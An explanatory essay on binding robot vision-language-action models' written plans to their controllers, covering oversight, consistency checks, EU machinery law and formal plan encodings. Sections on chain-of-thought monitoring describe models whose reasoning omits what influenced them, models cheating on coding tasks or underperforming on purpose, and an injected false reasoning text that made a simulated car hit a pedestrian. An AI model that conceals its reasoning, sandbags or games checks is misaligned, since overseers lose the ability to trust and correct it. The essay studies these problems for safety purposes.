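# Should a robot's stated plan be binding on its own controller?

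## What it means for a robot's stated plan to bind its controller

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements for a robot or vehicle. Before moving, some VLAs write a short text, such as a description of the scene or a sentence like "pick up the soup". Researchers call these models reasoning VLAs. The text is the model's stated plan. The controller is the part of the system that turns observations, and usually the plan, into motor commands or a path.

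A robot's movements sometimes don't match its stated plan. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that has to put a can of alphabet soup and some butter into a basket. The model correctly writes that it now needs to pick up the soup, but the gripper then closes on the cream cheese.

Binding the controller to the plan means adding a mechanism that, while the robot is working, stops or changes an action because it does not fit what the model wrote. With this mechanism, the arm would leave the cream cheese alone without anyone having to write a rule about cream cheese, because the mechanism would check the arm's actions against the model's own sentence.

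These models are changing fast. Google DeepMind's newest robot VLA dates from November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented it as the company's most capable. In December, NVIDIA (2026) described how to use Alpamayo, its family of reasoning models for driving, to steer other kinds of robot.

### One cycle of a reasoning VLA

The cycle starts with an observation, which consists of camera images and the robot's readings of its own joint positions. The model generates text from this observation and the instruction. In the system that Wu and colleagues built, the text lists all the steps of the task, then the steps already done, then the step to do now. Next the model produces an action chunk, a short run of movement commands that the robot carries out, in whole or in part, before it takes a new observation. The model then either writes a new plan or continues acting under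 the old one. In Wu and colleagues' system, the model makes that choice itself by emitting one marker to begin text and another to begin movement.

*π0.5* (2025) describes a household robot from the company Physical Intelligence whose model produces text less often than movement commands. The model writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and a separate set of weights, the action expert, then generates a chunk of movement targets from the subtask and the current images. The chunk contains target positions for the arms, gripper and torso and target speeds for the wheeled base, with 50 of each per second. Simple feedback controllers drive the motors towards these targets, with no path planner or collision detector in between.

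The amount of movement one sentence covers depends on the system. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, a planning model issues an instruction like "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA breaks this into steps of a few seconds each, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and sometimes breaks those into smaller motions, such as closing the gripper. At 50 commands a second, a three-second step spans 150 commands, so checking whether the action fits the plan means comparing one sentence with a long list of numbers.

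### Why the action can depart from the plan

Write $o$ for the observation, with the instruction folded in, $z$ for the plan and $a$ for the action chunk. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the model's policy, the probabilities it gives to each possible output, as a product:

$$p(z, a \mid o) = p(z \mid o)\; p(a \mid z, o)$$

The plan term, $p(z \mid o)$, is the probability of writing a given plan after a given observation. The action term, $p(a \mid z, o)$, is the probability of a given movement given both the plan and the observation. It includes $o$ because the controller receives the images the model used to write the plan, as well as the plan itself. The controller can therefore get its movement directly from the images.

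The product is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any model that outputs a text and a movement, so it does not constrain the movement to follow the text. It holds even when the action term has the same value for every $z$, in which case the arm would move identically under "pick up the soup" and "pick up the cream cheese".

Most cases are presumably milder than that. Suppose the model writes "pick up the soup" every time, but in its training data the arm usually took whatever stood where the cream cheese now stands. The text makes the soup more likely, while the image makes the cream cheese more likely. If the action term gives the cream cheese a probability of 0.3 (an invented number), three attempts in ten will end in a mismatch on average, even though the plan is correct every time.

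Training may not teach a model to use its stated plan, because using the plan may not improve its performance. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same data, varying only whether the action expert could read the plan the model was writing for the current step. On four benchmarks, covering robot arms and driving, the model whose action expert never saw the current plan did as well as the one whose action expert could read it. Learning to write plans improved the shared part of the network enough that the action expert didn't need to read them. As they point out, the model generates the plan from the same context that the action expert already has, so reading it adds computation but no new information. This doesn't prove that the model that could read its plan ignored it, but it does mean that good task scores aren't evidence that the plan affects the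 robot's movement.

A stricter version removes $o$ from the action term. Foutter and colleagues also write this version down, as a chain in which each stage of reasoning depends only on the stage before it and the action depends only on the last stage. They call it the strongest form of behavioural faithfulness. It works only if the plan contains all the information needed for the movement. "Pick up the soup" doesn't give the can's position or width, or whether a mug is in the way, so an arm given only those words could not pick up the can. *π0.5* applies this restriction in part. Its action expert receives the subtask text and the observation but never the user's original request, so the request can reach the arm only through the plan, while the images still reach it directly.

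The resulting mismatches are easy to find in current models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, collected scenes in which a driving model's text committed it to going left or right, and checked whether the model's path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The two figures come from different sets of scenes, but on the set used for Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA still matched in 66 of 74. The endpoint is a crude measure, since a car that nudges left on a road bending right may well finish to the right, but this alone seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

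A robot's stated plan can differ from the outcome of its actions or from the process that produced them, and binding addresses only the first problem. Wu and colleagues define their gap as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome, so an arm that reaches for the soup and knocks it over has also failed. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) defines a gap between the model's stated rationale and whatever determined its motion. An arm can pick up the soup as planned for reasons unrelated to the text. A plan is faithful when it reflects the process that produced the action, and blocking mismatches with the outcome does not make it faithful. Foutter and colleagues show that under their strict chain every plan would pass a perfect consistency check, while a model that passes may still compute its actions by a route that bypasses the text.

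### A consistency check is not a safety check

A consistency check tests whether an action fits the stated plan, whatever the merits of the plan. A safety check tests whether an action respects fixed limits, such as a minimum distance from people, whatever the plan. Either can pass while the other fails. With "pick up the soup" as the plan:

| | Fits the plan | Does not fit the plan |
|---|---|---|
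| **Safe** | The gripper closes on the soup can after a clear approach. | The gripper closes gently on the cream cheese. |
| **Unsafe** | The arm takes the shortest path to the soup, through the spot where someone is resting a hand. | The arm swings towards the cream cheese and sweeps a glass off the table at someone's feet. |

The gentle grasp of the cream cheese would not trigger a force limit or collision detector, so only a consistency check catches it. The short path through someone's hand needs a safety check, because the arm is doing exactly what the model wrote. The same is true when the plan itself is dangerous, such as when the model writes that it will set the soup can on a lit burner and then does so.

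A safety check and a consistency check overlap when an action is both unsafe and contrary to the plan, and this overlap can be useful. Foutter and colleagues edited a cyclist into a driving scene and gave the scene to a model they had trained only for path accuracy. The model wrote that it should slow down, but it sped up. A consistency check could flag that without any knowledge of cyclists, by comparing the word "slow" with the rising speed.

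The top right cell of the table is awkward because it holds two different cases. In one, the robot picks up the cream cheese, which is an error. In the other, the arm starts toward the soup but jerks back because a child has reached in front of it. Jerking back departs from the plan to pick up the soup, but it is safe and is what everyone in the room would want. A consistency check that only compares movement with text will treat the two cases alike.

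Existing robots differ in which checks they have. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes low-level safety subsystems, such as collision avoidance, alongside the model's written reasoning about safety. The household robot in *π0.5* sends its targets straight to the motor controllers without either kind of check.

### Four strengths of binding

A designer can tie the controller to the plan loosely or tightly. Four arrangements cover most of the range, and they differ in what happens to the robot's reach for the cream cheese.

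The loosest sense of binding makes the plan an input to the controller. Most reasoning VLAs already have this, which is called plan-conditioned control. Nothing compares the movement with the text afterwards, so on a strict reading the plan isn't binding, though it can influence the movement a lot. In *Reasoning as a Distribution*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a VLA whose plan is a small set of numbers, drawn from a distribution over options such as which object to grasp or which route to take. Steering that plan towards a request raised the share of executions that followed the request from 48% to 94%. They also found that an explicit plan helps most when it contains information that the observation doesn't already determine, which is consistent with what Lu and colleagues found. The other 6% of executions still didn't follow the request, and the robot carries those out too when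 the plan is only an input.

A tighter arrangement uses the plan to choose among actions. The controller proposes several chunks, a verifier (the program or model that checks consistency) scores each one against the text, and the robot executes the one that fits best. Wu and colleagues steer their arm in roughly this way. If the plan calls for a different item and three of ten proposed reaches go to the cream cheese, the robot takes one of the other seven. But if all ten do, even the best-scoring one puts cream cheese in the basket.

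A veto fixes that problem by placing a gate between the controller and the motors that blocks any action that fails the check. If all ten reaches are bad, the arm makes none of them. But the robot then needs something else to do, and the plan "pick up the soup" doesn't include an alternative.

The strictest arrangement treats a mismatch between plan and action as evidence about the controller as a whole, not just that action. An arm that reaches for the cream cheese when the plan is to fetch soup may have misread the whole table, in which case its next proposal deserves little more trust than the last. The mismatch therefore triggers a handover to a person or a simpler controller. Engineers have long built systems that step in when a capable but unverified controller is about to cross a safety limit (the Simplex architecture and shields are the standard designs). The new element is stepping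 in when the controller disagrees with a plan the robot has just written.

These arrangements are easy to combine. A robot might feed the plan to its controller, choose the candidate action that best fits the plan, block all the candidates if none fits well enough, and call a person after three blocks in a row.

### The case for binding and the case for leaving the controller free

People who favour binding want a robot's stated plan to be reliable. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* argues that readable plans help both trust and safety, because someone who can see the robot's written steps can inspect what it is about to do and predict what comes next. That benefit depends on the steps matching what the robot does. On the figures from Manalu and colleagues, a passenger who reads "nudge left" in a car running Alpamayo-1.5 learns almost nothing about which way the car will go. The passenger is arguably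 worse off than with no text, because the text gives them a reason to look the wrong way.

The opposing view is that a controller has to be free to react to what the plan did not foresee, because it receives new images many times before the plan's current sentence is replaced. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a run in which a humanoid is picking up a water bottle with its right hand when the bottle slips and lands near its left. The next written step is to pick it up with the left hand. The robot recovers well and the plan is updated quickly, but until then the plan still assigns the job to the right hand, and any sensible movement of the left would count as a violation.

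Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the conflict in *VLADriveBench* as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. A car that acts on its text will also act on errors in it, while a car that ignores bad text produces text that is useless as an account of what it does. They tested the first risk in a driving simulator by replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with an assurance that the road was clear and an instruction to accelerate. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it had stopped every time when it wrote its own text. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. In Manalu and colleagues' tests of the same model, the words "left" and "right" meant little, but Nguyen and colleagues looked at speed, not direction. Their simulator's images were also unlike the model's training data, which probably made it rely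 on the text more than it would on a real street. A strict veto on actions that don't match the stated plan would not have saved the pedestrian, because it would have blocked the car from braking.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the plan or the movement is wrong more often. For the robot arm, Wu and colleagues found that the written plans were correct every time on familiar tasks and that most failures arose in the movement, so binding looks like an obvious gain there. The case for binding is weaker in Google DeepMind's long household tasks. With its specialised planning model, the system in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* had a failure rate of 22%, with 9 percentage points from wrong plans or instructions, 9 from the action, and 4 from ending a step too early or too late. With an off-the-shelf planning model, the failure rate was 44.5%, with 25.5 points from the plan and 13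 from the action. Holding the arm to its instructions could have helped only with the action failures, because in the planning failures the instruction was already wrong and a stricter controller would have followed it more exactly.

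## What a binding plan gives the people who oversee the robot

Someone who oversees a robot can use its stated plan to approve or refuse an action before the robot moves, and to decide whether to interrupt while it is moving. After an accident, they can use the logged plan to work out what happened. Binding helps with each use to a different degree, so a designer should decide which use matters most before choosing a mechanism.

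### Why people oversee the plan and not the commands

People read about four words a second, so the eight-word step "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" takes about two seconds to read. If the robot takes three seconds to carry out the step, the reader has one second left to judge it and press a button. That might be just enough time for someone with nothing else to do. But at 50 commands a second, the robot executes 100 commands while the person reads that step, too many for anyone to review live.

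A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in the same two seconds, so a passenger can't approve each manoeuvre. Approving every step suits slow work with pauses in it. For other tasks, a person can realistically approve only the plan for the whole task, such as the list of steps for packing a suitcase, which covers several minutes of movement.

A person can also just watch the robot, but it is hard to tell whether its arm is reaching for the right object until the arm has almost reached it.

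### Approving, interrupting and reconstructing

Suppose a care worker approves the plan "take the jug, fill the glass, bring the glass to the bed". If the plan isn't binding, the arm may do something else. With a gate, the worker's approval also covers the arm's movements, as far as the verifier can judge them. This works only if the gate compares actions with the text the worker approved. If the model rewrites the plan halfway through and the gate switches to the new version, the robot is acting on a plan nobody has approved. The designer could require fresh approval for every new step or, to save time, only for steps that involve a new object or place.

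A binding plan helps overseers interrupt the robot mainly by giving them early warning. An overseer who reads "put the soup can on the burner" can see the danger while the arm is still over the table. Binding also allows a failed check to alert the overseer, who then doesn't need to watch continuously and could perhaps look after several robots. However, the check must always let a stop through. A crude check might treat stopping as a departure from "bring the glass to the bed" and block it.

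An investigator wants to know what the robot did and why. A timed log of the plan, the proposed action, the verifier's score and the gate's decision shows much of what the robot did, including whether the arm departed from the plan, whether the verifier detected the departure and whether the gate let the action through anyway. The log doesn't show why the model chose the action, because an action can match the plan's text even when something else in the image caused it.

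Investigators may also be unable to see part of the record if the robot's planner is a commercial language model. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models expose only summaries of their reasoning. Google's cloud service shows the full text in its console but returns only a signed token to programs. The robot's own log would still contain the instruction sent to the arm, but an investigator would have to ask the provider for the reasoning behind it.

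### How many dangerous actions each arrangement catches

A person who only reads plans will miss any danger the plan doesn't mention. Let $f$ be the share of dangerous actions that the plan announces, and $m$ the share of those that the reader catches. The reader then catches $fm$ of all dangerous actions. Now add a consistency check that blocks a share $g$ of the unannounced ones. The total becomes

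$$fm + (1-f)\,g$$

The values below are invented, but they show how the parts interact.

| Arrangement | $f$ | $m$ | $g$ | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 45% |
| Reader and check | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 80% |
| Inattentive reader and check | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 45% |
| Reader and check, few dangers announced | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 74% |

The sum assumes that catching an action prevents the harm, which is true only if the reader has time to act and whatever the robot does instead is safe. It also assumes that the reader stays just as attentive once the designer adds the check.

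The value of $g$ also depends on how many unannounced dangers depart from the plan, because a consistency check can block only actions that do. Taking the short path to the soup through someone's hand, for example, is consistent with the plan. If 80% of unannounced dangers depart from the plan and the verifier detects 87.5% of those, $g$ is 0.7. If the plans are so vague that only half depart, $g$ falls to about 0.44 and the total to 67%.

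The third row of the table is the most worrying. If people start approving dangerous plans because they trust the check to catch problems, the check won't help, because it passes dangerous actions that follow a dangerous plan. With these numbers, the whole gain disappears once the reader's catch rate falls from 90% to 20%.

The true result could be worse than that, because the formula counts only dangerous actions that the controller proposes. An unbound controller sometimes departs from a dangerous plan, as Alpamayo-1.5 did in Nguyen and colleagues' simulations when a stopped car filled the lane. A strict gate would remove that protection, and the formula leaves out any crashes that would result.

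The check also reduces the benefit of announcing more dangers. With only a reader, each extra percentage point of dangers announced adds 0.9 points to the total. With the check in place, it adds only 0.2, the difference between $m$ and $g$, because the check would have blocked most of those actions anyway.

### Whether models write down what matters

Most of the evidence on $f$ comes from language models, which write a chain of thought, a working-out in text, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that reading this text offers a real but fragile opportunity to catch misbehaviour. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

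They gave two reasons why the text might be informative. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information flows upwards through the layers, and the model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down as text, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought. The second is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues considered propensity useful but not generally robust.

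The necessity argument seems weak for robot movement. A robot can knock a glass off a table without a long chain of reasoning, and the models that Lu and colleagues trained moved equally well without reading the current plan. That leaves the propensity argument, but Korbak and colleagues also warned that training the text directly, for instance to follow a certain style, may make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. Developers commonly train the text directly when they teach robot models to write plans from examples.

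The newest measurements weaken the necessity argument even for language models. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models hard problems with and without a piece of information, such as a patient's sex in a medical diagnosis. They compared how often the information changed the answer with how often the chain of thought mentioned that effect. If a model gives the right diagnosis 62% of the time with the information and 50% without it (invented figures), then at least 12 of every 62 right answers, or 19%, depended on the information. An informative chain of thought should mention the information's influence in at least that share of the right answers.

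To make sure the reasoning was necessary, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the answer without writing. Among the correct diagnoses, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% and another clinical attribute at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning, so an attribute could affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning the model needed to reach it. They tested four models from the open Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and the rates may differ in other models, but the result shows that necessary reasoning isn't always complete.

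Results elsewhere are mixed. Bürger and colleagues describe earlier work in which monitors were highly reliable at catching models that cheated on coding tasks, and other work in which monitors had uneven success at spotting models that underperformed on purpose. They also separate questions about an output, such as whether code is a cheat, from questions about what influenced it. Someone approving a plan or deciding whether to interrupt a robot mainly needs to know what the robot will do, which a consistency check tests. An investigator also needs to know what influenced the robot. Bürger and colleagues found failures on that kind of question, and binding helps least with it.

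*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a test that is easier to run. A language model grades the text on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning behind the output). "Pick up the soup" would score very high on legibility but low on coverage, because it leaves out the route, the speed and the hand on the table.

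None of this supports relying on the text alone. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines what developers would need before they could base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on reading a model's reasoning. One requirement is showing that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing anything. Even a weaker version covering smaller harms, such as a broken glass, would be hard for a robot to meet, because its controller may be able to make a harmful movement without any text.

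### How people respond to a plausible plan

The reader's catch rate, $m$, depends on people, and the evidence about them is discouraging. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of methods for explaining AI decisions, describes experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and didn't judge its content. It cites a neuroradiology study in which fluent written rationales from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

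People can also overtrust robots. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and participants were more likely to trust the robot. Asked to explain the conflict, they most often concluded that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. This overtrust appeared whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency.

Neither work tested a robot that shows its plan before moving, so it is uncertain how much plan previews would lower $m$. A plan is at least easier to check than a diagnosis, since the overseer can often see the soup and the burner. But binding may worsen the problem in one way. If the robot reliably does what its text says, people will have good reason to trust the text as a prediction of its movement, and they may then start to trust that the plan is wise.

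*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people do something active before they accept a recommendation, such as explaining why it might be wrong. For a robot, the approval screen could ask the overseer to pick out the riskiest step. An operator could also occasionally add bad plans to the approval queue, with the robot disconnected, and count how often people refuse them. It would be better to measure $m$ this way than to assume it is 0.9.

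### What EU law requires

EU law is moving towards requiring robots to communicate their plans to people, but it does not explicitly require their controllers to follow those plans. The main text is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the version on EUR-Lex (2026), machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy must, where relevant, communicate to operators comprehensibly what they are going to do and why. It seems open to argument whether "self-evolving" covers a robot whose model stops learning before sale.

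The regulation doesn't require the machine to do what it communicated. Still, if a robot often announces one thing and does another, its manufacturer would find it hard to claim that the robot communicates what it is going to do. Binding the controller to the stated plan is one way to make that claim true. Communicating why the robot will do something is harder, for the reasons Bürger and colleagues found.

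Several other requirements affect the design of a gate:

- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. This is a fixed limit, so it calls for a safety check.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, which rules out a gate that blocks stops for departing from the plan.
- The manufacturer must set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change them in ways that could create a hazard. A consistency check takes its limits from whatever the model has just written, so it seems a poor candidate for a safety function.
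- For autonomous mobile machines, a remote supervisor must receive alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations. The supervisor's controls may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. On a plain reading, they couldn't include a box for rewriting the plan.

The logging rule is narrower than an investigator would like because it covers only the decisions of software-based safety systems. It requires those logs to be kept for one year, solely so that the manufacturer can show an authority that the machine conforms. The rule probably wouldn't cover a log of ordinary plans, such as which groceries to pack, and it gives an injured worker no right to see the data.

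The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that duty difficult to enforce and argues that the law neglects design and context as causes of the bias. An approval screen with one large green button is an example of a design cause that remains even when users are told about automation bias.

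Article 14 will now apply to most robots indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026, EUR-Lex), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, took machinery out of the part of the AI Act where the article applies directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk AI in products the AI Act still covers directly, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's own requirements from the same date. Uses that the Act lists separately as high-risk, such as biometric identification, must meet them from 2 December 2027. Cars are covered by a separate approval law.

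Whether a consistency check counts as high-risk AI depends partly on its purpose. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that systems used solely for purposes such as performance or convenience no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger people. A check that only stops an arm from packing the wrong groceries would probably not be a safety component, but one that the manufacturer relies on to protect bystanders would be.

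Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change temporarily leaves machine makers without equivalent AI-specific rules. That is a fair description of 2027, but the amending law also postponed the rules for other regulated products to August 2028, so machinery falls behind them only if the Commission misses its deadline. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. How much protection the later rules add will depend on what the Commission writes.

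## Writing the plan so that a machine can check it

A verifier can't compare "pick up the soup" with 150 motor commands until a person or a program has turned the sentence into a condition that the commands meet or break. That condition is the commitment the gate enforces. The table shows the four main ways to write one, applied to a car whose model writes "slow down for the crossing and let the pedestrian pass".

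| Form | What the sentence becomes | What it loses | Who or what translates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action class | "Decelerate" | Where, how much and why | A language model picks the class |
| Symbolic step | "Yield at crossing", which requires a pedestrian on the crossing and ends with the crossing clear | Speed and path | A language model picks from steps that an engineer has defined |
| Temporal-logic formula | Speed stays below 2 m/s whenever the car is within 5 m of the crossing | Anything the robot can't measure | A language model or a specialised translator |
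| Region | The car stays in its lane and behind the line until the crossing is clear | Speed and purpose | Vision and mapping software turn words into coordinates |

### Action classes

The simplest method sorts both the text and the movement into a few classes and checks that they match. VLADriveBench, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses three classes for speed, which are accelerate, maintain and decelerate. Even with so few classes, a phrase can be ambiguous. "Maintain speed to follow lane" means holding steady when a car is cruising, but a car that has barely pulled away needs to accelerate first. The benchmark's rules therefore give each phrase a set of allowed classes that depends on the car's current speed.

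| Text | Up to 1 m/s | Between 1 and 5 m/s | 5 m/s and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maintain speed" | Accelerate | Accelerate | Maintain or accelerate |
| "Speed up" | Accelerate | Accelerate | Accelerate or maintain |
| "Slow down" or "stop" | Decelerate or maintain | Decelerate | Decelerate |

The meaning of "keep a safe distance" depends on the time to collision, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The phrase counts as "maintain speed" when that time is above two seconds and as "slow down" otherwise.

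The movement gets a set of classes too. The rules compare the car's current speed with its target speed for the next step. Above 1 m/s, a change of more than 10% counts only as accelerating or decelerating. A smaller increase, or no change, counts as both maintaining and accelerating, while a smaller decrease counts as both maintaining and decelerating. At 1 m/s or below, the threshold is 0.1 m/s instead of 10%. A target speed below 0.05 m/s always counts as decelerating. The text and the movement agree if their sets share at least one class.

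Suppose the model writes "maintain speed" when the current speed is 4 m/s, so the only allowed class is accelerate. A target of 4.1 m/s passes because it counts as maintaining or accelerating, but 3.9 m/s fails because it counts as maintaining or decelerating. If the current speed were 6 m/s, the same drop of 0.1 m/s would pass.

Nguyen and colleagues made their rules lenient so that their evaluation wouldn't penalise models for ambiguity that a human reader couldn't resolve either. A gate that reused these rules could not distinguish "maintain speed" from "speed up", because both allow exactly the same classes at every speed. It would also accept a target of 3.99 m/s for "slow down" at 4 m/s.

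The rule for keeping a distance has a more serious flaw. Nguyen and colleagues relate its threshold to the two-second rule that drivers learn, but their rule divides the gap by the closing speed, while the drivers' rule divides it by the driver's own speed. If one car follows a metre behind another and both are doing 8 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the rule lets the following car accelerate.

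Three language models sort the text into groups by majority vote, and they agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 samples. This comparison doesn't test the rules that turn each group into a set of allowed actions, and the tailgating problem is in those rules.

### Symbolic steps with preconditions and effects

A symbolic step names an action and lists what must be true before and after it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) uses the example of moving a book from a table to a sofa. To pick up the book, the robot needs a free gripper and must have the book within reach. Afterwards, the robot is holding the book, which is no longer on the table. Each of these conditions is a predicate, a statement about the world that is either true or false. A program can check the whole list of steps before the robot moves by confirming that each step's preconditions hold after the effects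 of the earlier steps.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built around this kind of check. A language model proposes a list of steps in PDDL, a standard planning language. A validator called VAL then simulates the list and reports the first step whose preconditions don't hold, and the language model repairs the plan. With an open-weight model running on the researchers' own hardware, the planner completed 98.5% of 134 simulated household tasks.

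A valid list of steps can still go wrong when the robot carries it out. Quartey points out that a goal such as "the book is on the sofa" can't express a requirement to avoid part of the room on the way. The software's record of a step's effects can also be wrong. In Nukapotula and colleagues' execution loop, the software records the effects as true after dispatching the robot, because the planning file lists them. A monitor tracks the motion, but nothing confirms the effects. An arm run this way could close its gripper on the cream cheese while the software recorded that it was holding the soup.

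A learned skill can help by predicting which predicates its movement will make true. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes skills called PACTS, which are trained to generate a chunk of movement commands together with a confidence between 0 and 1 that each predicate will hold at each future step. For "holding the soup", the confidences might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.95 (invented figures). Anything above 0.5 counts as true, so this skill predicts that the robot will be holding the soup from the third step.

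The robot executes the first action or the first few, then takes a new image and generates a new chunk with new predictions. It treats the prediction for the next step as its current state and continues until the skill's intended effects appear to hold. In a simulated task, the experimenters closed a barrier that the robot had opened, while it was pushing a block into place. The predictions no longer matched the plan, so the system replanned, reopened the barrier and finished the task.

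A gate could use the same predictions before the robot moves. If the plan is "pick up the soup" and the confidence for "holding the cream cheese" rises above 0.5, the gate can reject the chunk without interpreting a list of joint positions. Quartey and colleagues found that the predictions almost perfectly matched what the generated actions did. But generating the predictions and actions together didn't always make the predictions more accurate. On two simulated kitchen tasks, one version of the joint model classified predicates correctly 91% of the time, against 84% for a separate predictor, while another version scored 82% against 88%.

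These predictions are not independent evidence. If the model mistakes the cream cheese for soup, it will probably also predict that it is about to hold the soup, so the chunk will pass. Engineers also have to define the predicates by hand, so the gate can't detect an outcome they didn't list.

### Formulas with time in them

Temporal logic adds time to ordinary true-or-false conditions. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies it to measured quantities such as speed and distance. Its three main operators are "eventually" ($F$), "always" ($G$) and "until" ($U$), each with a time window. $F_{[0,10]}\,B$ means the robot reaches region B within the next ten seconds.

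An STL formula also gives each trajectory a score, called robustness. A positive score means the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative score means the trajectory violates it. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard rules. The score of a simple condition is its margin, so "speed below 2 m/s" scores $2 - v$ at speed $v$. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two scores, and "and" takes the smaller. "Always" takes the smallest score in the time window.

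Take the commitment "be below 2 m/s whenever within 5 m of the crossing". At every moment, the car must either be at least 5 m away or be moving at less than 2 m/s. If $d_t$ is the distance to the crossing and $v_t$ the speed at time $t$, the score is

$$\rho = \min_t \; \max(d_t - 5,\; 2 - v_t)$$

Here are two invented trajectories, with readings once a second. The margin is the larger of the two terms.

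| Time (s) | Car A: distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin | Car B: distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Car A's smallest margin is 0.6, so it passes. Car B brakes too late. At two seconds it is 3.7 m from the crossing and still moving at 2.8 m/s, so its score is −0.8 and it fails, even though it has slowed down enough a second later. A gate can calculate this from the planned trajectory and reject car B's path before the car drives it.

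The size of the score is hard to interpret because the formula mixes units. Car A's margin of 7.0 is in metres, while its margin of 0.6 is in metres per second. The sign is still reliable, but a designer who wants to rank trajectories by score should first put the terms on a common scale, for instance by dividing the distance margin by 5 m and the speed margin by 2 m/s. The score also depends on the sampling rate. If both cars brake evenly between readings, a continuous check would give about 0.4 for car A and −1.0 for car B. A car that broke the commitment only between two readings would pass the sampled check.

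STL can express order, deadlines and avoidance precisely, but only for things the robot can measure. Checking "Let the pedestrian pass" requires a detector for when the pedestrian has finished crossing. Someone also has to supply the figures of 2 m/s and 5 m, which aren't in the model's sentence.

### Regions, and checking waypoints before each step

A region limits where the robot or its hand may go. *T3 Planner* (2025), a system that turns instructions into robot trajectories, uses a predicate that is true when the robot is inside a named area. A corridor is a region drawn around an intended path. If a hand carrying soup must stay within 10 cm of a line from the table to the basket, a path that strays 7 cm scores 3 cm and one that strays 12 cm scores −2 cm.

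The corridor is easy to check and to show on a screen, but it doesn't specify what the hand is holding, so an arm could carry the cream cheese down the middle of it. Drawing the corridor also requires finding the basket in the image, so a vision error can put the whole region in the wrong place.

Nukapotula and colleagues check a robot's route against a formula before each step. Standard navigation software turns a step such as "move to aisle 3" into a series of waypoints, using the robot's current map of obstacles. A program calculates a robustness score for the waypoints. If the score is negative, the robot doesn't start the step. It keeps the steps it has completed, adds a fact such as "route blocked" to the planning problem and requests a new plan.

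They learned the formula from recordings of people driving a robot along pavements. It has 17 conditions that must always hold, such as staying at least 0.48 m from the nearest object. The robot had one collision across five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians. They also learned driving rules from separate recordings. Using these rules to filter a driving model's actions in a simulator cut collisions from 14 to 4.

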